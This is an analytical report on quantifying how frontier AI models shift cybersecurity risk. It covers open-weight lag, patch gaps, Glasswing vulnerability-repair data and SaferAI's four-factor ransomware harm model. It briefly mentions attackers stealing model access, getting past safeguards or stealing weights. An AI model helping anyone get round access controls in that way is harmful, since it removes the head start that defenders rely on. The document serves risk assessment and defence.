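Suppose the hauliers' supplier needs one month to find and fix the flaw in its portal, and Tarn takes up to another month to install the patch.

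| Supplier gets access to the closed model | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
| After 2 months | Just in time | 3 months to spare |
| After 5 months | 3 months late | Just in time |

The real head start was just as uneven. Glasswing's first partners had access about seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were published, and the June group had it about five months before. A researcher who first qualified for a Mythos-class model in October had less than two months. These are upper limits, because Kimi matched Mythos 5, which was stronger than Mythos Preview, so a weaker open model might already have been able to find some of the same flaws. People who stole access or got past safeguards also didn't have to wait for an open model.

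An assessor can also use the lag to forecast what anyone will be able to download in a few months, for which the best guide is what the best closed models can do now. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest range, dates from September. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Until then, open models should be noticeably weaker. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long.

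### Why the next lag may differ

These figures come from a handful of models and very few developers. In July AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made that jump on AISI's new ranges, but one case doesn't show that the lag will stay the same. If Moonshot had kept the model's parameters private, the best downloadable model in December might have been months further behind.

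The lag may also depend on what closed developers do. The Decoder reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's work, meaning it trained its own model on Anthropic's model outputs. If open models keep up this way, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting such copying better or by keeping their strongest models in-house, where rivals can't collect the outputs. Keeping them in-house would also concentrate the capability further. If Moonshot could have reached the same level without copying, neither step would give defenders much more time.

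Secret models make the lag even harder to calculate. AISI measures it from a closed model's release, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. Those months don't help defenders outside the company prepare unless they have access to the model. If somebody steals the parameters, the lag falls to zero, so an assessor should work out which shared systems would still be unpatched if that happened tomorrow.

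## Subtracting what defenders gain

A head start over open-weight models helps defenders only if they use it to remove flaws. An assessor who counts only what attackers gain from a model will overstate the danger, while one who believes every defensive announcement will understate it. The quantity to estimate is the net change:

net change in harm = extra harm from attackers who use the model − harm that defenders prevent with it

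Suppose a region's companies suffer 1,000 break-ins a year, and a new model would raise that to 1,500 if nobody's defences changed. If defenders use the model to stop 30% of the 1,500, there are 1,050 break-ins, so the net increase is 50 rather than 500. If they stop 35%, the total falls to 975 and the model has made the region slightly safer. An error of five percentage points in estimating how many break-ins defenders stop can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether the model increases risk.

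An assessment should measure defenders' gains, like attackers' uplift, against what they could have done without the model. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that with well-designed tools, many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code. A defender who already uses an older model may therefore gain little from the newest one.

### From a discovery to a repaired computer

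*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), from Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, describes the stages of repair. For Tarn's portal, the supplier would first confirm that a reported flaw is real and assign it to a programmer (*triage*). The programmer writes a patch, and colleagues test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Some patches then need another company's approval. For example, a mobile network may have to approve a phone update. Tarn's manager then installs the patch and may have to restart the server, because the faulty version can keep running until the restart.

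AI has sped up discovery the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In the British government's pilot, nine public bodies spent a month and £13,000 in model fees scanning their own published code. They identified 407 weaknesses, some of which they already knew about, at about £32 each before staff costs. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

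The pilot's staff still had to check the models' candidate findings, which came far faster than people could validate them. AI can also draft patches and run tests, but it can't make a mobile network approve an update sooner or give Tarn's manager a quieter day for a restart. If a warehouse scanner's maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody to write a patch.

### The DARPA challenge

The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review, calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs for the teams' systems to find and patch.

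In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA gives success rates of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for patching them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Those rates imply 63 planted flaws, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. On either count, the systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

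The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Twelve were in Java programs, and six were in programs written in C, an older language that much of the world's basic software uses. The teams supplied 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. Six flaws is a small sample, but the lack of patches for them is a reason not to assume that success with planted flaws carries over to old system software.

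The contest ended once a system produced a working patch, so it didn't test whether maintainers would accept the patch or customers would install it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The two figures cover different software, but the gap between 45 minutes and two weeks suggests writing the code is a small part of the delay.

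### How many Glasswing flaws got repaired

Anthropic's Glasswing partners have found 10,000 or more serious flaws, but there is no public total of how many they have repaired. Individual results are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies using a separate Anthropic product that runs on a publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

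Outsiders can follow the open-source flaws that Anthropic looks for itself. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

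Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the remaining reports are recent, and others may be false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the reported flaws aren't simply a subset of the reviewed ones.

The number of repairs is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed". The figure of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. It is the better figure for estimating risk because those patches protect users too.

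VulnCheck also worries that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) supports this concern by identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers can find a flaw independently while a report waits, attackers can too. The ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates, which VulnCheck cites as evidence, don't support the concern, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had entered twice.

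VulnCheck's criticism of quality is harder to answer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers agreed that 51.3% were. Anthropic's finding that 94.2% of candidates were real flaws covers only the 17% that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or won't fix. Applying that rate to all 37,966 candidates would greatly overstate the benefit. False alarms also take time that volunteers could have spent on repairs, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

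Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. But attackers would also have used few of them if defenders had fixed the useful ones in time, so the number alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

### More patches, but not more known attacks

Commercial software makers can hire people to handle the extra work, and Microsoft now publishes far more flaws than it did a year ago. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 1,178 in the same months of 2025. KBY is a little-known site, but it used Microsoft's own data, and its total is consistent with the count of more than 5,160 by 10 November in Greig's *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (2026). Microsoft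 credits AI with helping to find and fix so many, according to Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The number of flaws that Microsoft marked as exploited barely changed, from 23 to 21. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws, added 41 Microsoft entries in those eleven months, up from 38 a year earlier. This is decent evidence that a fivefold rise in patches doesn't cause a fivefold rise in attacks.

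It is weaker evidence that the patches prevented attacks. Many of the flaws may have been too obscure for anyone to use, in which case fixing them removed little danger. Microsoft also published about 85% of the year's flaws from July onwards, so attackers may not have exploited them yet. Google's count of exploited zero-days across all software makers doubled in August, so Microsoft may not be typical.

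### The patch gap in days

For a flaw that nobody exploited before the patch came out, Tarn's exposure is:

days exposed = day of installation − day an exploit appears

If an exploit appears two days after the fix and Tarn installs the fix after 30 days, Tarn is exposed for 28 days. Installing it after ten days cuts the exposure to eight days. If attackers have a 1% chance of getting in on each exposed day, the risk from this flaw falls from about 25% to 8%. Tarn now has to install fixes within 11 days instead of 30 to be as safe as it was when exploits took three weeks to write.

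Measured delays are much longer than that. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. If an exploit appears on day two, that leaves 85 days of exposure. CPO Magazine (2026) reports that the telecoms company Verizon found a median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the slowdown started before the strongest models appeared. Organisations in that study had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier.

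Some statistics make the delay look worse than it is. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from 1,293 firms in which 86% to 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. These percentages leave out flaws that have already been fixed. If a firm fixed nine out of ten flaws within a day and never fixed the tenth, almost all of its unrepaired flaws would be old.

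Many patching delays are deliberate. In a survey by the software security company Chainguard, 66% of security leaders at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their organisations at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unpatched, compared with 27% at companies with under $250 million. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) reports that large companies most often blamed disruption to their operations, while 59% of smaller ones had trouble testing patches. AI could help with the testing, but it is less likely to make a factory willing to stop production for an update.

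How much a ten-day schedule would help depends on how soon attackers strike. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 that suggest ten days is often too slow. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analysed 1,656 flaws on CISA's list and found that only about 23% had a confirmed attack within a week of publication, while 47% took more than a year. Heaton's data cover many years and depend on when CISA confirmed an attack, which can be long after the first one. Tarn should probably speed up its updates and also clear its backlog, since focusing on new flaws could lead it to neglect old ones, and vice versa.

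### Why danger can rise before it falls

Publishing a patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw it fixes. When a search uncovers many old flaws and vendors fix them, customers who are slow to install the patches can face attacks that might otherwise have come years later, or never.

Suppose Tarn's portal contains 20 unknown flaws. Without an AI search, attackers find one a year and can use it against Tarn for 40 days before a fix is in place. With an AI search, the supplier finds and patches all 20 in the first year, before any attacker does. Attackers then write exploits for two of the patches, each within two days. If the two periods of exposure don't overlap and the supplier adds no new flaws, the number of exposed days is:

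| | No AI search | AI search, Tarn patches in 30 days | AI search, Tarn patches in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 56 | 16 |
| Each later year | 40, until the flaws run out | 0 | 0 |

The search makes a slow Tarn less safe for a year and much safer after that, while a fast Tarn benefits from the start. In this example, the threshold between slow and fast is 22 days. Anthropic warned in May of the same problem on a larger scale, saying that the interim period, with flaws "rapidly discovered and slowly patched", brings new risks.

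A large number of patches can also lengthen the delay, though KBY Technologies points out that this depends on the product. Windows installs a month's fixes as one package, so a thousand fixes take a customer little more work than a hundred. With products that need separate updates, such as Microsoft's SharePoint server, somebody has to decide which update to install first.

### The case for a lasting defender advantage

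Anthropic wrote in June that it hopes Glasswing's work will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". This may be possible partly because a software maker can give a model its complete source code, while an outsider who attacks a closed product usually has to work backwards from the finished program. This argument is weaker for open-source software, which attackers can read too. Access to source code also helps Tarn only indirectly, since its manager doesn't have the portal's code.

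A better argument is that software makers can act before attackers do. Early access to the strongest models gives them a head start, and they can also search new code for flaws before releasing it, when outsiders have no copy to attack. A flaw removed at that point never has a patch gap. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks. AI can also help rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many of the errors that let attackers take control of a machine.

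Repairs also accumulate, because a patch keeps protecting every customer who installed it, while an attacker who loses a flaw has to find another. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes how continuously searching for flaws and repairing them might first become a normal part of writing software, and how organisations might later use AI to patch other companies' products without waiting for the maker. The essay calls these ideas speculation and points out that unofficial patches raise questions about correctness, compatibility and liability.

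### The case for a lasting attacker advantage

Defenders have to close every gap because attackers can succeed with just one. If a network has 50 weak points and its owner has a 98% chance of closing each one, independently of the others, there is about a 64% chance that at least one stays open. A model that can check all 50 with little effort is likely to find any left open.

The usual reply is that getting in is only the first step, and a security team that is watching can still catch the intruder later. If the intruder needs five more steps to reach the payroll server and the team has a 20% chance of catching each one, it catches the intruder about 67% of the time. Tarn has nobody watching, so that estimate doesn't apply there.

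Slow repair gives attackers a second advantage, because AI shortens the time it takes to develop an exploit more readily than the time it takes to get a fix tested and installed. This advantage could last as long as restarts interrupt work and patches sometimes break things.

The argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders is hardest to rebut for unmaintained systems. Better models keep making old flaws easier to exploit, and better vulnerability discovery doesn't help the owner of a machine whose maker no longer issues patches. Many servers may never get a fix for PHP2Shell, for example. Their owners can disconnect them, put protection in front of them or replace them, all of which cost money.

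Both cases could be right, but about different organisations. A browser maker that searches its own code for flaws and updates its users' software automatically has most of the defender's advantages, while a water plant with a 20-year-old controller has almost none. The overall balance depends on how many organisations resemble each, and on how much harm follows when one of them fails.

### Two measurements that would help to settle it

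The defender's case requires makers to remove flaws faster than new code adds them:

flaws next year = flaws now + flaws added − flaws removed

If a program gains 30 flaws a year and its maker fixes 20, the total grows by 10 a year. AI might raise the number fixed to 50. But if programmers also use AI to write much more code and add 60 flaws a year instead of 30, the total still grows by 10 a year, even though the maker can report two and a half times as many repairs.

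Patch volumes measure only the last term. Microsoft's 5,552 flaws could mean that its software is running out of flaws or that it contains far more than anyone thought. An assessor would learn more from repeating a search, with the same model and budget, on successive versions of the software. If each search finds fewer flaws, the number that this model can find is probably shrinking.

Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80 and 40 appear on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total is about 200, and both teams missed about 60. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true total is probably higher.

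The second measurement is whether weak organisations receive the benefit. An average can hide this completely. In the region with 1,050 break-ins, suppose that large companies used to suffer 200 break-ins a year and small ones 800, and that the new model would have raised both by half. Large companies use AI well and stop 90% of the attacks, while small ones stop 15%:

| | Before the model | With attackers' gains only | With defenders' gains too |
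|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 200 | 300 | 30 |
| Small companies | 800 | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,050 |

The total rises by only 5%, but break-ins at small companies rise by more than a quarter. The real increase could be larger, because criminals who fail against large companies may turn to small ones.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free scanning service for important open-source projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That rule is sensible, since an overwhelmed volunteer can't use more reports, but it leaves out projects that most need someone to do the repairs. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has taken on some of that work. Its Lightwell project had repaired 400 flaws by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

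An assessor should therefore measure installation times separately for small companies, public bodies and operators of old equipment, and record who does the installing. If the supplier hosts the hauliers' portal, it can apply a patch for all thousand hauliers on the day the patch is ready, and Tarn would benefit without its manager doing anything.

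## Combining the factors into an estimate

New attackers, cheaper attempts and faster patching are hard to compare because an assessor measures them in different units (people, dollars and days). The four-factor formula expresses all their effects as expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

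Suppose that 100 gangs attack companies in a region. Each gang makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 break-ins and $20 million of expected harm. Then a new AI model changes all four factors:

| | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
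| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $108 million | 5.4 times |

No factor more than doubles, but expected harm rises to 5.4 times its original level because the increases multiply. The $20 million is the *baseline*, the expected harm without the model. The extra $88 million is the *marginal risk*, the expected harm the model adds.

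As with the cheap attacks on hauliers, no single case would reveal this increase. A victim that loses $1.2 million looks much like one that lost $1 million the year before, and defenders who used to stop 98 attacks out of 100 now stop 97. The increase shows only when someone counts the attacks across the region and compares the total with the baseline.

### How SaferAI builds an estimate

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, many of them at the risk management organisation SaferAI, published one of the first systematic attempts to fill in this formula for AI. They began by choosing nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method:

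| Attacker's level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud through deceptive emails |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought login details; stealing login details to sell |
| OC3 | Overloading a company's website; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small power company; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker |

For each scenario, the researchers estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They used police, government and industry figures, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a security specialist reviewed each baseline. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into the steps in MITRE's catalogue and multiplied together the chances of completing each step.

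They then had to connect these factors to something testers can measure in an AI model. They examined more than 20 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid researchers. They matched each factor to one benchmark. They could then ask an expert, for example, how likely a gang would be to gain administrator's rights if it had a model that could solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty.

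No data answer that question directly, so the researchers relied on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of the approach, notes that America's nuclear regulator uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons at a workshop and answered again separately.

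This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step was repeated random sampling, known as *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and recorded the result. For the ransomware scenario, it did this 100,000 times. The results showed how common different totals were.

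Sampling avoids the overly wide range that comes from multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together. Suppose that each of the four factors in the invented case could be anywhere from half to double its best guess. Multiplying the four lowest values gives about $7 million, and multiplying the four highest gives about $1.7 billion, but all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is $27 million to $432 million.

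The errors may not be independent, though. An expert who underestimates a model's skill will probably underestimate several factors at once, which makes the true range wider. Drawing all the values in a sample from the same expert captures some of this effect, because it keeps that expert's high or low guesses together.

### Ransomware against a small company

The ransomware scenario shows how much judgement goes into each number. It covers gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software. Tarn, with 200 employees and a customer portal, is a typical target.

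To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed there were 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide. They assumed 200 of these were gangs of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, and 32 of those both stole data and encrypted it. Because about 29% of ransomware attacks start with a software flaw, they reduced the 32 to about 10.

They estimated how many attempts each gang makes in a year in three ways. They got 150 from a gang's working hours, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working hours.

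An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step:

| Step | Chance without AI | Most likely chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | 60% | 66% |
| Run its own software | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator's rights | 70% | 76% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 81% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 93% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 91% |
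| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 82% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | 11% |

The column with AI comes from the simulated experts. The overall chance rises by more than 70%, although the chance at any single step rises by no more than 11 percentage points.

Without AI, a successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those that do pay about $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

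10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers checked this estimate against other evidence. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. If every affiliate earned at that rate, total ransoms would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis recorded worldwide in 2024. However, the figures also imply about 13 successful attacks per gang each year, while the records the researchers used suggested about 35.

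With the best AI of late 2025, multiplying the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor gives 12 gangs × 215 attempts × 11% × $0.91 million, or about $258 million. This is about two and a half times the $102 million baseline, which was calculated the same way. Random sampling from the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely total of $103 million, with 90% of the samples between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. That $103 million is not directly comparable with the baseline, because it is the most common result of sampling rather than a product of most likely values.

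Expected harm is the average of all the samples. It is higher than the distribution's peak because most samples are fairly small but a few are enormous. The most expensive 5% of samples alone add at least $87 million to the average.

### What the nine models found

AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud. This is weaker evidence of a general rise in harm than it sounds, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

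The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which excluded some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Because part of the fall was an artifact of the simulation, the lower estimates are poor evidence that AI made spies less dangerous.

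In the models, neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers had a consistent advantage. The number of attempts was not the largest contributor to the change in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. This reasoning is doubtful because the Seoul gang's number of victims later rose sharply.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. But they also disagreed about how the criminal market works. Some thought that skill was not the main obstacle to joining a ransomware group, since LockBit, once the largest, had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

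Some experts also misjudged how much they knew. An expert who judged this well would give wider ranges for guesses that were further from the group's average. On a scale where 1 means an expert did this perfectly and 0 means that distance and range width were unconnected, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing.

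The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts, so their totals may also be too low.

### Where the method falls short

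The two benchmarks are out of date. "Current AI" in the study meant models that solved about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. A year later, the strongest models can take over a hardened test network. The study also estimated the harm from a model that could solve every task the study used. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely total for such a model is nearly double, at $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. That estimate is probably a better guide to today's models, but it still rests on answers from 2025. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), AI developers accept that such models of attack need regular updates.

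Some of the links between benchmarks and factors were weak. The researchers used Cybench to estimate whether victims would pay a ransom, though they admitted that Cybench has little to do with negotiation. They also assumed that a model able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones. In BountyBench, the best model had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest tasks. They converted this into an ability to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though the model had solved only two of them.

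Direct measurements could replace some of these guesses. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for AISI, tested how much AI helps less skilled attackers. But such studies are expensive and can't test models that don't exist yet, and nobody could run one on real state hackers attacking real targets.

Measuring harm in dollars makes the scenarios comparable but hides some of the damage. If ransomware stops a hospital's scanners for two days, the repairs may cost less than an insurer's losses from stolen records, yet patients could die. An assessor should list deaths, injuries and interrupted services beside the dollar figure rather than try to price them all.

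The scenarios also cover too little of the world's cybercrime to add up to a global total. The one that includes Tarn covers about 10 of an assumed 200 ransomware gangs of that size. Another approach is to start from total losses and work out how large a percentage increase AI would have to cause to add a given amount. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) does this for $1 billion and $10 billion. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, since an extra $10 billion is a 10% rise if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but only 1% if it costs $1 trillion. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that most estimates of these losses, including widely cited ones, lack a detailed explanation of how the data was collected or analysed.

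A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the work, made the more basic criticism that the factors affect one another. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch far more of them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. The commenter would rather describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do each year, because experts can account for these reactions.

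SaferAI's researchers accepted that treating the factors as independent limits their models. They could add *copulas*, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together, but the experts would then have to estimate those too. They argued that narrow questions are easier to answer, and cited older studies in which breaking a problem down had improved estimates. They also worried that if they asked experts for a single total, each expert would imagine a different scenario. The commenter replied that experts who agree on every narrow question can still disagree about the total, and that the researchers' choice of formula then hides the disagreement.

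Both sides have a point, so an assessor should ask experts to estimate the total directly as well as the factors. If the factors multiply to $108 million but most experts expect $500 million, the formula may be missing something, or the experts may be picturing different attacks. SaferAI's researchers hope to make this comparison in future.

### Counting the same effect twice

Multiplying the factors exaggerates the harm if one effect appears in two of them. Suppose a gang has a 2% chance of breaking into a company with one attempt, and AI lets it try each of ten companies twice a year. An assessor can count this as 20 attempts with a 2% chance each, or as 10 companies with a chance of almost 4% each. Either way, the gang breaks into about 0.4 companies a year on average. Multiplying 20 attempts by 4% counts the effect of the second attempts twice, which doubles the estimate.

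Murray and colleagues removed several overlaps of this kind. They left out "defence evasion", one of MITRE's steps, because a gang that gets caught has already failed at some other step. Their damage calculation already used the share of victims who pay a ransom (30%), so they did not include it in the chance of success. A gang that cannot find a target or the right tools makes fewer attempts, so they assumed that these preparations had succeeded in every attempt.

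Overlaps between scenarios are easier to miss. If AI leads a gang to switch from invoice fraud to ransomware, the estimate should move that gang from the fraud scenario to the ransomware scenario. The scenario about stealing login details to sell already includes losses from ransomware gangs that buy them, so adding a separate scenario for those gangs would count the same losses twice.

The choice of baseline can cause a similar error. SaferAI's baseline includes no useful AI, so the difference from it measures the effect of all AI, not just the newest model. If the $88 million in the invented case were the effect of all AI, and five developers each attributed all of it to their own model, their estimates would add up to $440 million.

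### Adding access, defence and shared failures

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of the AI model. They suggest an extra factor for the chance of getting that access. This factor should apply only to the marginal risk, since criminals without access can still attack as they did before:

harm with limited access = baseline + share with access × marginal risk

In the invented case, if 40% of existing and would-be attackers can get full use of the model, expected harm is $20 million + 0.4 × $88 million, or $55.2 million. An assessor should leave this factor out if the number of attackers already accounts for access, as it does in the earlier calculation of how many newcomers can get enough help from a model.

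The next factor is how much harm defenders prevent by using the model. If they prevent 25% of the remaining harm, it falls from $55.2 million to $41.4 million. They would have to prevent about 64% to bring it back to the baseline. Defenders' gains also depend on access. The BIS's *A Mythos moment?* (2026) points out that the effect on systemic risk depends on who can get the most advanced tools, who has the computing power to run them, and what people stand to gain. Some of the benefit will again be counted twice if an attack's chance of success is estimated from recent attacks on companies that already use AI for defence.

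The four factors describe separate attacks, so shared failures need their own line:

expected harm from a shared failure = chance of the event per year × total damage if it happens

Suppose an attack on a flaw in widely used software would cause $2 billion of damage, and the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack from 1% to 2%, after allowing for access and defence. The expected yearly harm rises from $20 million to $40 million.

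| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks, everyone has access | $20 million | $108 million |
| Separate attacks, 40% have access | $20 million | $55.2 million |
| Separate attacks, after defenders' gains | $20 million | $41.4 million |
| Shared failure | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total of the last two rows | $40 million | $81.4 million |

Harm now doubles instead of rising 5.4 times, and almost half of the harm comes from an event that will probably not happen in any given year. An assessor should report the two lines separately, because the average hides the rare disaster, as it did with the hauliers' shared flaw. The assessor should also leave victims of the shared failure out of the count of separate attacks, to avoid counting them twice.

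### A figure, a range or a ranking

A single figure is reasonable when an assessor has plenty of recent data and little has changed. An insurer that has paid thousands of ransomware claims can estimate next year's average claim fairly well. Estimating how a new AI model will change that average requires judgement at almost every step, so a range better reflects the uncertainty. The top of SaferAI's range for ransomware against small companies is about 200 times the bottom, and quoting only the $103 million figure would hide that spread.

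Assessors also need to state what a range measures. SaferAI's ranges show how unsure the estimators are about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. A 5% chance that the average exceeds $1.75 billion is different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year. Somebody preparing for a bad year would find it more useful to know the chance that a year's losses exceed a given amount, but to calculate that, an assessor must model rare and extreme losses separately.

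A ranking of scenarios can be sound even when the totals are wrong. If every scenario's cost is overestimated threefold, the order stays the same. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* gives an example from nuclear power. In 1975 America's nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the chance of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor faults, rather than spectacular failures, as the main sources of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from faults of that kind.

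Rankings are unreliable when the errors differ between scenarios. The simulated experts tended to underestimate quantities more than probabilities, so a ranking based on their estimates could place a scenario with many new attackers too low. A simple check is whether the order holds across the scenarios' full ranges. If one scenario would cost $30 million to $90 million and another $200 million to $1 billion, the second is clearly worse. A third with a range of $20 million to $400 million overlaps both, so the assessor shouldn't give it a definite rank.

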